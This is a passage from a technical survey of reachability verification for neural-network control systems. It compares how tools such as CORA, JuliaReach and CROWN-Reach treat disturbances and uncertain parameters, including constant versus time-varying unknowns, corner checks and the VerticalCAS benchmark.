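max over x in X̂ₖ of d(A + BΥ)x + d(Bγ + c) + max over ω of dω

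Here Υ and γ are the slope and offset of one of the network's linear bounds. For each control input, the method selects the upper or lower bound, whichever pushes the state further in direction d. The matrix A + BΥ combines the plant with the network's response, so the method includes the feedback before it maximizes. For the car, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.65.

Maximizing the objective in several directions gives the faces of a box or polytope. Because the objective is linear, a linear program can find each maximum, and for simple sets such as ellipsoids a closed formula gives the same answer about ten times faster. The noise adds one constant per direction per step. ReachLP also covers bounded sensor noise, which widens the region where the network's linear bounds must hold and also passes through the network's response into the plant.

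ReachLP has no parameter set, because Everett and colleagues assume that A and B are known. A user can convert an uncertain parameter to additive noise. Suppose the car responds to u with a gain p between 0.9 and 1.1. Since |u| is at most 0.55, the error (p − 1)u is at most 0.055 in absolute value. Keeping that bound for the whole run gives a final limit of 0.41 metres on the offset. The noise limits may vary with time, so the user can instead recompute the bound from the current set at each step. The error bound then shrinks with the set, which lowers the final limit to 0.344 metres. The exact worst case for a gain that may vary is 0.322 metres. The conversion gives a slightly larger limit because it lets a low gain weaken the network's correction while a high gain amplifies the 0.05 gap in its bounds.

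Tools can model an actuator limit, such as a motor's maximum torque, by adding two ReLU layers to the end of the network. These layers reproduce exactly how the actuator clips the network's command, but the tool then has to bound their ReLUs too, which can make the result looser.

### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope is a centre c plus a sum of vectors gⱼ, called generators, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1:

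{c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, with every βⱼ between −1 and 1}

A zonotope can be long and slanted, so it can represent two variables rising together, which a box cannot. The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes is easy to compute by adding their centres and combining their lists of generators.

The car's starting set is x = α with α between −1 and 1. Writing β for the gap in the network's bounds and γ for the wind gives

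u = −0.5α + 0.05β
x⁺ = α + u + 0.1γ = 0.5α + 0.05β + 0.1γ

The cancellation happens automatically because α is the same symbol in x and u. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) builds on this idea by keeping the symbols throughout the loop to preserve the linear dependencies between plant and controller.

In each period, the wind adds a generator, and the approximation of the network adds more. After 50 periods the wind alone has added 50 generators, so tools merge them from time to time, an operation called order reduction. For example, the generators (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) form a slanted parallelogram with area 3, and the smallest box around it has area 9. This enlargement is called the wrapping effect. The box also discards the information that the two coordinates tend to rise together.

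Products of uncertain factors cause another problem. With an uncertain gain p = 1 + 0.1ρ, the car's next offset contains the terms −0.05αρ and 0.005βρ. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent a product of two factors, so the tool must replace each product with a new independent factor. A polynomial zonotope can keep the term in αρ, and so preserves the fact that it is zero when the car starts at the centre of the lane. Polynomial zonotopes can also be curved and non-convex.

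CORA, a MATLAB tool, uses polynomial zonotopes for neural network loops. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) describes how it handles the network. For each neuron, the tool finds the range of possible inputs, approximates the neuron by a quadratic function on that range, and applies the quadratic to the set. It then adds an interval that covers the approximation error. For a ReLU neuron with inputs between −1 and 1, one suitable quadratic is (x + 1)²/4, which is never below the ReLU and at most 0.25 above it. The straight line x/2 + 1/4 can be off by 0.25 in either direction, so its error interval is twice as wide. The quadratic's advantage shrinks when the input range lies mostly on one side of zero.

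The quadratics add terms in every layer, so Kochdumper and colleagues recommend order reduction after each layer of a deep network. For the plant, CORA's general definition of a reachable set includes both the disturbances w and the parameters p.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and a remainder interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The polynomial expresses a later state as an explicit function of the starting state. This suits sample-and-hold control, because the torque during a period depends on the state at the last reading, not the current state.

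A tool can represent a disturbance w in a Taylor model as a symbolic variable in the polynomial or as part of the remainder interval. If w is a symbolic variable, the tool can follow its effect through later steps, but a variable that stays in the polynomial for the whole run represents one fixed value. To cover a disturbance that keeps changing, the tool can let w range over all of W at each integration step and put its effect in the remainder. The remainder does not show which part came from w, so a later correction by the controller cannot cancel it. For the car, the Taylor model after one step is 0.5α + 0.1γ + [−0.05, 0.05] with a symbolic variable for w, and 0.5α + [−0.15, 0.15] with the effect of w in the remainder. An uncertain parameter can also be a symbolic variable.

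JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it converts the set from a Taylor model to a zonotope before the network and back afterwards. Its developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries for the 2026 competition, and the run time on the unicycle benchmark fell from 16 seconds to 7.

CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN's linear relaxation and the plant with Flow*, an established Taylor-model library. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it combines the linear bounds and the Taylor models symbolically, so the plant analysis starts with the network's output still expressed as a function of the state. The network analysis can run on GPUs, while the Taylor models run on CPUs.

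Both W and P make sets wider, and Taylor polynomials are least accurate on wide sets. Xie and Alanwar give an example with the sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) found in many networks. On the interval from −4 to 4, its Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is wrong by as much as 3.46, although the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. Increasing the degree makes the error larger, because the Taylor series around zero converges only within about 3.14 of zero, the distance to the complex numbers ±πi, where the sigmoid becomes infinite. A steeper sigmoid has these points closer to zero, so its series converges on a shorter interval.

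Their alternative is a Chebyshev polynomial fitted to the whole interval instead of to its midpoint. At degree 10, the error is 0.00044. The polynomial zonotopes and all the other operations stay the same, and each step adds a rigorous error bound through a Minkowski sum. As a result, some specifications in their closed-loop experiments changed from "unknown" to "proven".

The gain from the Chebyshev version depends on which functions the loop contains. For plants with only polynomial terms, the two versions give identical sets. For sines and cosines, the widest interval that the Chebyshev version can certify is at most about twice as wide as the other version's, so the pendulum's own equation would benefit little. Xie and Alanwar study discrete-time maps without a disturbance. One could include a bounded additive disturbance w as another term in the Minkowski sum. Their certificates also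 leave out the error from replacing a continuous plant with a discrete one, which Xie and Alanwar suggest adding in the same way.

### Star sets

A star set resembles a zonotope whose factors must satisfy linear constraints:

{c + α₁v₁ + … + α_q v_q, with Cα ≤ d}

A star set's constraints let it represent any bounded polytope and describe a ReLU more tightly than a zonotope can. For inputs between −1 and 1, the smallest convex region around the ReLU's graph is a triangle with area 0.5. A star set can use exactly that triangle, while the zonotope version uses a parallelogram with area 1. Adding a box of disturbances to a star set adds new vectors and new limits on their factors.

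Star sets can represent a ReLU network's output exactly by splitting in two wherever a neuron could be either on or off. A network with v neurons can then produce up to 2ᵛ sets, as Kochdumper and colleagues point out. In a control loop, the number of sets multiplies from one period to the next, so early tools merged them into one convex set or box, which often made the result much larger.

NNV, another MATLAB tool, uses star sets for the network. It relies on CORA for nonlinear plants, according to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). NNV took part in the 2025 competition but not in 2026. Jafarpour and colleagues cite it as an example of the input-output approach, in which the plant analysis receives the full range of the network's outputs. In that case, the precise star sets tighten the range for u but do not provide the cancellation between x and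 u that kept the car's set small.

### What the developers document about w

The unicycle is the only competition benchmark with an explicit disturbance w. CORA verified it in 8.0 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 10.5 and JuliaReach in 7.1. There is no result for immrax, although its method accepts disturbances directly.

Of these, only JuliaReach's entry states how the tool treated w. Its developers modelled the disturbance "as a constant with an uncertain initial value", in effect an extra state whose rate of change is zero. Their proof therefore covers every constant disturbance in the range but does not directly cover one that varies during the run. Sasaki and colleagues do not state whether CORA and CROWN-Reach allowed w to vary. The submitted code is public, so readers can check which claim each tool proved.

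The difference is probably small for this benchmark. An acceleration error of 0.0001 lasting the full 10 seconds changes the speed by 0.001 and, if uncorrected, the position by about 0.005, while the goal region is 0.6 wide in speed and 0.4 wide in its narrower position coordinate. JuliaReach still needed high precision, but its developers attribute this to the car reaching the goal only at the last moment.

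The table compares the tools using descriptions from their developers and the papers above. "Not stated" means that the information is missing from the competition reports' descriptions of the tool.

| Tool | Set type | Form of w | Form of p | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immrax | Box or polytope | Any bounded w in f, worst case on each face | Extra components of w, free to vary | Lost links between state variables |
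| ReachLP | Box or polytope | Additive, from a box, new at each step | None; convert to additive noise | Gap between the network's linear bounds |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotope | Uncertain input from a bounded set | Parameter set in the general framework; no competition benchmark uses one | Merged generators and neuron approximation errors |
| JuliaReach | Taylor model for the plant, zonotope for the network | Constant extra state in the unicycle benchmark | Constant extra state, by the same method | Remainder intervals and changes of set type |
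| CROWN-Reach | Taylor model with linear network bounds | Additive in the unicycle benchmark; treatment not stated | Not stated | Gap between linear bounds, and remainder intervals |
| NNV (2025) | Star set for the network, CORA's sets for nonlinear plants | Not stated | Not stated | Separate bounds on plant and network |

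## Does it matter whether an unknown quantity stays constant?

A drone usually has the same mass throughout a flight, but the wind can change at any moment. A bounded set P of possible values can therefore support two different claims:

*For every fixed p in P, the closed loop meets the specification.*

*For every signal p(t) that stays in P, the closed loop meets the specification.*

A guarantee that holds for every signal within the bounds also holds for every constant value within them, because a constant is one possible signal. It is therefore sound to treat a drone's constant mass as varying, but the proof must then cover unnecessary cases in which the mass changes during flight. Treating a gusting wind as constant is unsound because it leaves out motions that can happen.

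In *Inner-Approximating Reachable Sets for Polynomial Systems with Time-Varying Uncertainties*, Xue, Fränzle and Zhan (2018) make "every signal" precise by allowing every measurable function of time with values in the bounded set, including functions that jump arbitrarily often. Many models need both constant and time-varying unknowns. In the reachable set that Huang and colleagues define for linear plants, the matrices A and B are uncertain but fixed for the whole run, while the input may follow any signal in its set.

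Assuming that the wind is constant can give a false result for the car from the previous section. The car's offset from the lane centre follows x⁺ = x + u + w, where the crosswind effect w is at most 0.1 metres in either direction per one-second step. If the network overcorrects with u = −1.5x, the offset follows x⁺ = −0.5x + w. When the car starts at the centre and w is always 0.1, the offset goes from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.075 and settles at 0.067 metres. When the wind reverses at every step, the offset goes from 0.1 to −0.15 to 0.175, and its size approaches 0.2 metres. A car with 0.15 metres of room on each side is therefore safe in any constant wind within the bound, but a wind that keeps reversing can push it past that limit.

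For some loops, the worst case is the same whether the unknown quantity stays constant or varies. Suppose the network's output is within 0.05 metres of −0.5x, as in the previous section, and the car responds to it with an uncertain gain between 0.9 and 1.1. If the gain may vary, the worst-case offset approaches 0.322 metres. A constant gain of 0.9 gives the same limit (0.55 × 0.322 + 0.045 + 0.1 ≈ 0.322), because the weakest response is the worst one at every step. Whether the quantity stays constant matters when its most harmful value changes during the run.

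### A spring that changes stiffness

An oscillator is the standard example of a system whose worst value keeps changing. Take a weight on a spring,

x″ = −k x, with k in [0.9, 1.1]

which starts at x = 0 with speed 1. If k is constant, the quantity (x′)² + kx² stays at 1 for the whole run. The weight passes the centre at speed 1 every time, and turns back at a distance of 1/√k, which is between 0.953 and 1.054. These limits hold however long the run lasts.

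Now let k vary, and make the spring soft on each outward swing and stiff on each return:

1. The weight leaves the centre at speed 1 with k = 0.9 and turns back at 1.054.
2. At the turning point, k jumps to 1.1. The weight is momentarily at rest, but the stiffer spring holds more energy, so kx² rises from 1 to 1.1/0.9 = 1.222.
3. The weight returns to the centre at speed √1.222 = 1.106.
4. At the centre, k drops back to 0.9. This costs no energy, because the spring is not stretched there.

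Each half cycle multiplies the speed by 1.106, and the next swing is wider by the same factor. After ten cycles, both have grown by a factor of about 7.4, and they keep growing without limit. No fixed k produces growth, so simulations that hold k at either extreme, or at any of a thousand values in between, would not reveal it.

If the real spring has a constant stiffness, modelling k as varying makes a long-horizon safety claim impossible to prove. A more precise tool wouldn't change this, because the model with varying k does violate the claim.

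A controller that adds damping can remove this growth. Suppose the network's output acts like a force −cx′, which opposes the motion and takes energy out in every swing. The loop is stable for every signal k(t) if the damping removes more energy than the changing spring can add. For this range of k, that requires c to be above about 0.064. With c = 0.05, the oscillation shrinks to about a fifth of its size over ten cycles for every constant k, but grows by a factor of about 1.5 for the worst varying k. With c = 0.2, it shrinks by about 19 percent per half cycle even for the worst varying k.

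A strongly damped loop may have little difficulty passing the harder test, in which the parameter can vary over time, and then the user need not decide whether the parameter is constant. But the damping a real network provides depends on the state, and sample-and-hold control delays it, so the verifier has to show that enough damping remains throughout the reachable set.

### Keeping a constant constant

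One way to tell a tool that a parameter is fixed is to make it an extra state with a rate of change of zero. The oscillator then has three states:

x′ = v, v′ = −k x, k′ = 0

The starting set includes the interval [0.9, 1.1] for k, which is treated as an extra state. The equation for k keeps it constant, so each run keeps the value it starts with. Nextjournal's *Week #4*, a tutorial on JuliaReach's library for plants, treats five uncertain coefficients this way in a model with two variables, so the tool analyses seven states. In a neural network control system, the network must not receive the extra state as an input unless the real controller can measure it.

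Even one extra state can make a linear plant nonlinear. The oscillator is linear for a known k, but when k is a state, the term kx is a product of two states, so the tool needs a method for nonlinear plants.

The other way is to write the parameter with a symbol, such as k = 1 + 0.1ρ with ρ between −1 and 1, and keep the same symbol in every step. CORA separately implements fixed and arbitrarily varying parameters, for both linear and nonlinear plants. Its neural network loops accept any of these plant types, so a user can choose whether to prove a claim about fixed parameters or varying ones.

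Some methods, such as the embedding method behind immrax, always let unknown parameters vary over time. Harapanahalli and Coogan's segway proof therefore treats all eleven of its 2 percent errors as varying.

### How a box loses the link

The equation k′ = 0 keeps k constant only as long as the tool tracks which states belong to which values of k. After 1.58 seconds, the oscillator with k = 0.9 is at x = 1.051 and has almost stopped. With k = 1.1 it is at x = 0.950 and has just turned back. The true set at that moment is a curve between these two points in the space of x, v and k, and x decreases along it as k increases.

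If the tool encloses this curve in a box, the box includes the point x = 1.051, k = 1.1, which a spring with constant stiffness cannot reach. From one corner of the box, the weight returns to the centre at a speed of 1.106, the same as when the stiffness jumps at the turning point. If the tool makes a new box near every turning point, its computed set grows at least as fast as the oscillation with varying k.

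The model still contains k′ = 0, so the user cannot detect this from the input. The result is still sound and covers more than the user asked for. A full box pairs every value of k with every state, so a tool that boxes the set at every control period covers every run in which k takes a new value at each reading. A user can rely on this stronger claim only after checking that the tool discards the whole link between k and the state every time.

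*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) calls a reachability algorithm dependency preserving if its computed set yields a function that approximates each run, within a known error, from that run's initial state and input. The same idea applies to a parameter stored as an extra state, and it suggests a test. The user can substitute one value of the stiffness, such as k = 0.9, into the final set. If the set has kept the dependence of x and v on k, it shrinks to a small neighbourhood of the run with that stiffness; otherwise, the ranges of x and v stay the same.

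Some operations fall between these two cases and lose only part of the dependence on ρ. Order reduction merges generators of a zonotope, and the merged part no longer depends on ρ. JuliaReach's conversions between Taylor models and zonotopes, which *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) proves sound, can have a similar effect. A zonotope can represent a linear relation between a parameter and a state but can only enclose a curved one, so some of the link may be lost each time the controller reads the state. The paper contrasts this with Verisig, an older tool that rewrites a network of sigmoid neurons as a chain of differential equations, and so can keep the dependencies in one Taylor model through both plant and network.

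### Both cases for linear plants

Huang and colleagues give two algorithms for linear plants without a network, one for constant parameters and one for varying parameters. Both algorithms use polynomial zonotopes, but they treat the symbols differently.

Over a step of length Δt, a linear plant with a fixed matrix A multiplies the state by

e^(AΔt) = I + AΔt + A²Δt²/2 + …

If A contains an unknown ρ, then A² contains ρ². The algorithm for constant parameters treats both factors as the same ρ, so it bounds ρ² between 0 and 1. It also keeps ρ in later steps and adds sets so that terms in ρ can cancel. Because the input may vary, the algorithm gives the input's symbols new identifiers in each step but leaves the parameters' identifiers unchanged.

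The algorithm for varying parameters multiplies independent copies of A instead of using A², because the matrix may change within the step. The product ρ₁ρ₂ of two independent unknowns lies in [−1, 1], an interval twice as wide as the range of ρ². At the end of each step, the algorithm combines the sets with an ordinary Minkowski sum, since keeping a shared ρ would leave out runs in which the parameter changes.

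Huang and colleagues test both a constant and a varying turning rate on a car that drives at 10 metres per second. The rate is unknown but is at most π/2 radians (90 degrees) per second in either direction, and the car starts from a single known state. If the turning rate is constant, each rate leads to one position after one second, so the possible positions form a curve. If the rate may vary during that second, the possible positions fill an area. For example, a car that drives straight for half a second and then turns at the full rate ends up 9.50 metres ahead and 1.86 metres to the side. A car with a constant turning rate that gets equally far ahead ends up 2.69 metres to the side.

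Comparing only positions can miss the difference between a varying turn rate and a constant one. A car that turns at the full rate, left for half a second and then right for half a second, ends at the same point as one that turns left at half the rate for the whole second. But the first car faces straight ahead and the second faces 45 degrees to the left, so their positions will soon differ.

For the constant rate, the polynomial zonotope method covered two seconds in a single time step, took 0.25 seconds to compute, and closely followed the curved shape of the set. CORA's older zonotope method took 0.18 seconds but returned a much larger convex set. For the varying rate, Huang and colleagues shortened the horizon to one second because the problem is harder. Their method took 4 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the zonotope method, and was more accurate in most regions but not all.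 Drawing the resulting set with the standard splitting method took about two hours, and the drawing could still be a poor over-approximation.

The second example from Huang and colleagues is a platoon of four vehicles that must stay at least 42 metres apart even if communication between them fails. The uncertain parameters cover the plant both with and without communication. Huang and colleagues changed the original benchmark by making these parameters constant. Their method then took 9 seconds, compared with 15 for CORA, and gave a significantly tighter set. This is useful evidence about the algorithms, but the modified problem excludes a connection that works at first and then drops out, which is a natural way for communication to fail. The original benchmark includes this case because its parameters can vary over time.

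A neural network makes the closed loop nonlinear, so these algorithms do not apply to it directly. Huang and colleagues describe an extension that replaces a nonlinear plant with a linear one in each time step and includes the approximation error in uncertain matrices. This error changes as the state moves, so the extension has to use the algorithm for varying parameters even when every physical quantity is known. It would also treat a constant but unknown mass in the same matrices as varying, unless it kept a separate symbol for the mass.

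### The unicycle's disturbance

The unicycle benchmark shows how much a verdict depends on this choice. Its four states are the position (x₁, x₂), the heading x₃ and the speed x₄ of a simplified car:

x₁′ = x₄ cos x₃, x₂′ = x₄ sin x₃, x₃′ = u₂, x₄′ = u₁ + w

A network with 500 neurons in one hidden layer sets u₁ and u₂ every 0.2 seconds, and the car must reach a small goal region within 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues limit the error w to 0.0001 in either direction but do not specify whether it may change during the run. A constant w could represent a badly calibrated motor that always accelerates the car slightly too much or always slightly too little, while a varying w could represent wind or an uneven road.

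JuliaReach's proof treats w as a constant, so it covers every fixed calibration error in the range. Its developers split the starting set into 21 boxes by dividing the ranges of x₁ and x₃, but report no split of w. According to Manzanas Lopez (2022), they also treated w as a constant in the 2022 competition, where the proof needed 24 boxes and took 93 seconds. NNV failed to verify the unicycle that year.

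Neither CORA's competition entry nor its documentation shows how w enters the model. The unicycle example on CORA's *neural networks* page has the four physical states and does not mention w. If the competition code passes w to CORA as an uncertain input, the verdict covers every signal in the range, including gusts. If the code uses a fixed parameter, the verdict covers the same constant errors as JuliaReach's. The same two possibilities exist for CROWN-Reach. If both tools included the full range of w, each verdict proves at least the claim about constants.

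The three verdicts may therefore apply to different problems, and the run times may be for tasks of different difficulty. Here w is so small that letting it vary is unlikely to change the outcome. But the network reacts to every deviation, and if it overcorrects, an alternating error can be worse than a constant one, as with the car in the crosswind. Running JuliaReach again with a new w in each control period would cover most of the difference between a constant and a varying w.

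### Between constant and free

A model can also hold an unknown constant for one control period, after which it may take any value in its set. This assumption lies between a constant unknown and one that can change at any time. The tool gives the unknown a new symbol at each reading. For the unicycle, this means 50 independent values of w instead of one.

Some errors do stay constant over each control period. If the motor rounds the network's command to the nearest available setting, the rounding error stays the same until the next command. Wind can change within a period, so a model that holds the error constant misses some of its effects. Suppose the acceleration error is +w for the first half of a period of length h and −w for the second half. The final speed is the same as it would be without the error, but the position shifts by wh²/4. A constant error can't shift the position without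 also changing the speed. For the unicycle, this shift is only a millionth of a unit per period, but it grows with the square of the period.

Discrete-time models raise the same issue because they use one disturbance value per step. That value can represent a changing wind if its set includes every total effect the wind could have during a step. A set containing only the effects of constant winds would be too small.

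For the oscillator, holding k constant for 0.05 seconds at a time makes almost no difference. The pattern that makes the amplitude grow changes k only about every 1.6 seconds, so the amplitude can still grow by a factor of about 7.4 in ten cycles.

A limit on the rate of change helps much more. If k can change by at most 0.01 per second, it needs at least 20 seconds to cross its range and can change very little within one swing. The worst pattern of changes then increases the amplitude by about 0.5 percent per half cycle, or about 10 percent over ten cycles, and a damping coefficient of about 0.003 is enough to stop the growth. Such a limit suits quantities like the friction in a joint as it warms up, if measurements support the limit.

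To model this, the user makes k a state again, with k′ = r, where r is a disturbance that can vary freely between −0.01 and 0.01. The tool must also enforce the limits on k itself. Otherwise the computed range widens by 0.01 per second at both ends, and after ten cycles, or 63 seconds, it runs from 0.27 to 1.73. Cutting the set back to the allowed range is sound because the real k never leaves that range. Star sets can include the two limits as exact linear constraints, but cutting a zonotope at a limit generally produces a set that is not a zonotope.

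If an unknown quantity follows a known type of curve over time, constant parameters can describe it. For example, a vehicle that burns fuel at a steady rate has mass m₀ − qt, where the initial mass m₀ and the burn rate q are uncertain but fixed. These two constants replace an arbitrary mass signal, so the proof no longer has to cover cases where the vehicle gains mass.

When a drone drops a parcel, its mass changes too abruptly to satisfy a limit on the rate of change, but it changes only once. The model can use one constant mass before the drop and another after it, with an unknown drop time. Allowing only one jump can make a large difference. In the undamped oscillator, a single jump in k can raise the speed at the centre from 1 to at most 1.106, however long the run lasts. Randomized training often draws a new mass for each simulated run and keeps it constant throughout, so those runs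 would not include the drop.

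## Is it enough to check the extreme parameter values?

Checking only the extreme parameter values is not always enough for a timed specification on a plant with a neural network controller, because an intermediate value can cause a failure even when every extreme value is safe. For a pendulum whose mass lies between 0.45 and 0.55, this check would cover only the lightest and heaviest masses. With several uncertain parameters, it would cover only the corners of the box P, where every parameter is at its lowest or highest value. Theorems justify checking only the corners for certain plants and claims.

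### Where corner checks are valid

The shortcut works for one step of a discrete-time plant if the next state is affine in p, meaning a constant plus multiples of the parameters:

x⁺ = f₀(x, u) + p₁f₁(x, u) + … + p_q f_q(x, u)

For a given state, the network's output u is the same whatever p is. The next state for any p in the box is therefore a weighted average of the next states at the corners. If the next states at the corners all lie in a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the next state for every p does too. This can fail for a set that is not convex, such as the region outside an obstacle. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left with the lowest gain and on the right with the highest, a gain in between may steer it into the obstacle.

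The same averaging can give a proof that holds for all time. Suppose that for every state in a convex set S and every corner of P, the next state is also in S. Then S is a robust invariant set, meaning that a loop that starts in S never leaves it, even if p changes at every step.

For a linear plant x′ = Ax with polytopic uncertainty, engineers often look for a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀQx, which is positive everywhere except at the origin. Its rate of change is xᵀ(AᵀQ + QA)x, which is affine in A. If a single matrix Q makes this rate negative at every vertex, the rate is negative for every A in the polytope, so V keeps falling and the state converges to the origin. The argument holds at each instant, so A may vary over time. The argument also extends to neural controllers if quadratic constraints bound the neurons, because those constraints do not involve A.

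All the vertices must share the same Q. Checking that each vertex is stable by itself is not enough, as two matrices show (a semicolon separates the rows):

A₁ = [−1 4; 0 −1] and A₂ = [−1 0; 4 −1]

Both matrices have −1 as their only eigenvalue, so both plants converge to the origin. Their average, [−1 2; 2 −1], has an eigenvalue of +1, so the plant halfway between them diverges.

Kharitonov's theorem allows separate checks for a different kind of uncertainty. A linear differential equation with constant coefficients is stable if every root of its characteristic polynomial a₀ + a₁s + a₂s² + … has a negative real part. If each coefficient can lie anywhere in its own interval, and the leading one cannot be zero, four polynomials decide the matter, whatever the degree. With − for the lower limit and + for the upper, starting from a₀, their coefficients follow these patterns:

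- − − + + − − + + …
- + + − − + + − − …
- + − − + + − − + …
- − + + − − + + − …

This is because a stable polynomial can become unstable only if a root crosses the imaginary axis, where s = iω. There, the even powers affect only the real part of the polynomial and the odd powers only the imaginary part. At each ω ≥ 0 the possible values therefore fill a rectangle, and the four polynomials give its corners. If all four are stable, the rectangle never touches zero as ω increases. For example, a cubic s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ with positive coefficients is stable exactly when a₁a₂ is greater than a₀, so the worst case has the highest a₀ and the lowest a₁ and a₂.

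Kharitonov's theorem covers only constant coefficients. The spring from the previous section, with damping 0.05, has the polynomial s² + 0.05s + k. It passes the test for k between 0.9 and 1.1, but its oscillation can grow when k varies over time within that range. With a neural controller, the theorem applies only to the linearized loop near an equilibrium. It shows that the pendulum with T = −θ − θ′ returns to upright from nearby for every constant torque coefficient a in its range, but not whether θ is below 1 after half a second.

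### Monotone and positive systems

Simulations at the extreme values can bound a reachable set if the effect of each parameter never changes direction. In *Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity*, Meyer, Coogan and Arcak (2018) express this condition using sensitivities, which are the derivatives of the state at time T with respect to a parameter or an initial value. If each sensitivity keeps the same sign over all allowed initial values and parameters, then for each state variable, one simulation gives the lowest possible value and another gives the highest. A plant with n state variables needs at most 2n simulations, and sometimes two are enough for all the variables. The lowest and highest values define the smallest box that contains the reachable set.

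For a coasting car with uncertain drag, the extreme drag values give the bounds on speed and distance, since more drag always reduces both. Feedback can break this kind of relationship. A heavier car accelerates more slowly at first, but a controller may respond with so much throttle that the heavier car later goes faster than the lighter one.

The 2025 paper *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* uses a related property for linear plants with a neural controller and an interval for each entry of A. It considers positive systems, whose state variables never become negative, like the amounts of water in a group of tanks. The loop is x′ = Ax + Bπ(Cx), where B and C have no negative entries. The network's output must lie between γ₁y and γ₂y for every input y = Cx in a chosen range. The certificate then requires two conditions:

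- A_low + Bγ₁C has no negative entries off its diagonal, which keeps the state from becoming negative.
- Every eigenvalue of A_up + Bγ₂C has a negative real part.

The certificate therefore requires checking only two extreme matrices, one at each end of the intervals. Because the state is never negative, raising an entry of A or the slope of the network can only raise the state's rates of change, so the upper matrix bounds the growth of every plant in the set, including plants whose entries vary over time.

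The paper's example has three state variables and is unstable without control. Each of the nine entries of A can vary by 1, which gives 512 corners, and the network's slope lies between −3 and −2.44. Every row of the upper closed-loop matrix sums to −0.32, so its slowest component decays as e^(−0.32t). Raising the upper limit of every entry by another 0.11 would eliminate this margin. On two versions with time delays, the check took about 0.00005 seconds, while a method based on integral quadratic constraints took 2.2 seconds on one and could not certify the other.

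The pendulum does not qualify for this certificate because its angle can be negative and its linearized closed-loop matrix has a negative off-diagonal entry, 2 − a. Even for plants that qualify, the certificate proves local stability from non-negative starting states and does not give the reachable set at a particular time.

### A one-neuron counterexample

A loop with one state and one ReLU neuron is enough to make corner runs fail:

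x(k+1) = x(k) + a N(x(k)), where N(x) = 1 − 4 max(0, x − 0.5)

The loop starts at x(0) = 0, and the gain a is an unknown constant between 0 and 1. The network outputs 1 until x exceeds 0.5, after which its output falls steeply, reaching −1 at x = 1. Two steps give these results:

| Gain a | x(1) | N(x(1)) | x(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
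| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The runs at both extreme gains end at 0, but the full set of possible end states is [0, 1]. If x(2) has to stay below 0.9, checking only those two runs would miss the failure at a = 0.5.

Letting the gain change between steps makes the reachable set larger. A gain of 0.5 followed by a gain of 1 leads to 1.5, and the full set is [0, 1.5]. The four sequences of extreme gains lead only to 0 or 1, so trying every such sequence also misses the worst case.

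One cause is that the same gain acts in both steps, so a is multiplied by itself in x(2). Checking only the extreme values can then fail even when the controller is linear. With N(x) = 1 − 2x, the second state is 2a − 2a², which is 0 at both extremes and 0.5 at the midpoint. If the gain may change between steps, the same controller gives x(2) = a₁ + a₂(1 − 2a₁), which is affine in each gain separately, so some sequence of extreme gains always gives the largest value, here 1.

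The ReLU is another cause. Although the network's output never increases with x, the closed-loop map x + N(x) increases until x = 0.5 and then decreases. The state can reach 1.5 only if it is at x = 0.5 after the first step, and only an intermediate gain takes it there.

A tool can still use the extreme gains within each step, as long as it applies them to every state in its current set. The first step gives the interval [0, 1]. From that whole interval, a gain of 0 gives [0, 1] and a gain of 1 gives [0, 1.5], and their union, [0, 1.5], is exact for a varying gain. Corner runs fail because they continue only from the states 0 and 1.

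Over a long run, products of parameters can matter even without a controller. The undamped spring with k = 1 completes ten cycles in 62.8 seconds and then passes the centre moving right at speed 1. At that moment, the spring with k = 0.9 is about half a cycle behind and the one with k = 1.1 is about half a cycle ahead. Both are close to the centre and moving left at a speed of almost 1, so checking only these two extremes would miss the rightward velocity at k = 1.

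### The pilot's choices in VerticalCAS

The competition's VerticalCAS benchmark raises the same problem with a human choice in place of a physical parameter. The benchmark comes from *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019). A collision-avoidance system advises the pilot of one aircraft once a second while another aircraft, the intruder, flies level. Each of the nine possible advisories has its own network, and the network for the current advisory selects the next one. Each network's inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation.

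An advisory can allow the pilot a range of accelerations. After "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate by up to g/8 in either direction, where g is 32.2 ft/s². A pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute accelerates upward at between g/4 and g/3 until reaching that rate. The stronger advisories allow only g/3. In the competition, Sasaki and colleagues replace each range with three values, its two ends and its middle.

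The specification requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation after each of ten steps, for every choice the pilot can make. Ten steps with three choices allow up to 59,049 sequences. Tools that cannot handle all of them efficiently may follow one of two rules, either always taking the middle acceleration or always taking the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach tried both rules, and JuliaReach tried only the middle one. Wherever more than one tool ran a case, they agreed:

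| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| −22.5 | Verified | Falsified |
| −25.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
| −28.5 | Falsified | Falsified |

A short calculation shows how the verdicts for −22.5 can differ. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, and the first three advisories all call for an upward acceleration between g/4 and g/3. With the middle value, the separation falls to 102.8 feet after two seconds and then grows. With g/4, the separation falls to 100.1 feet after two seconds and 97.7 feet after three, which violates the specification.

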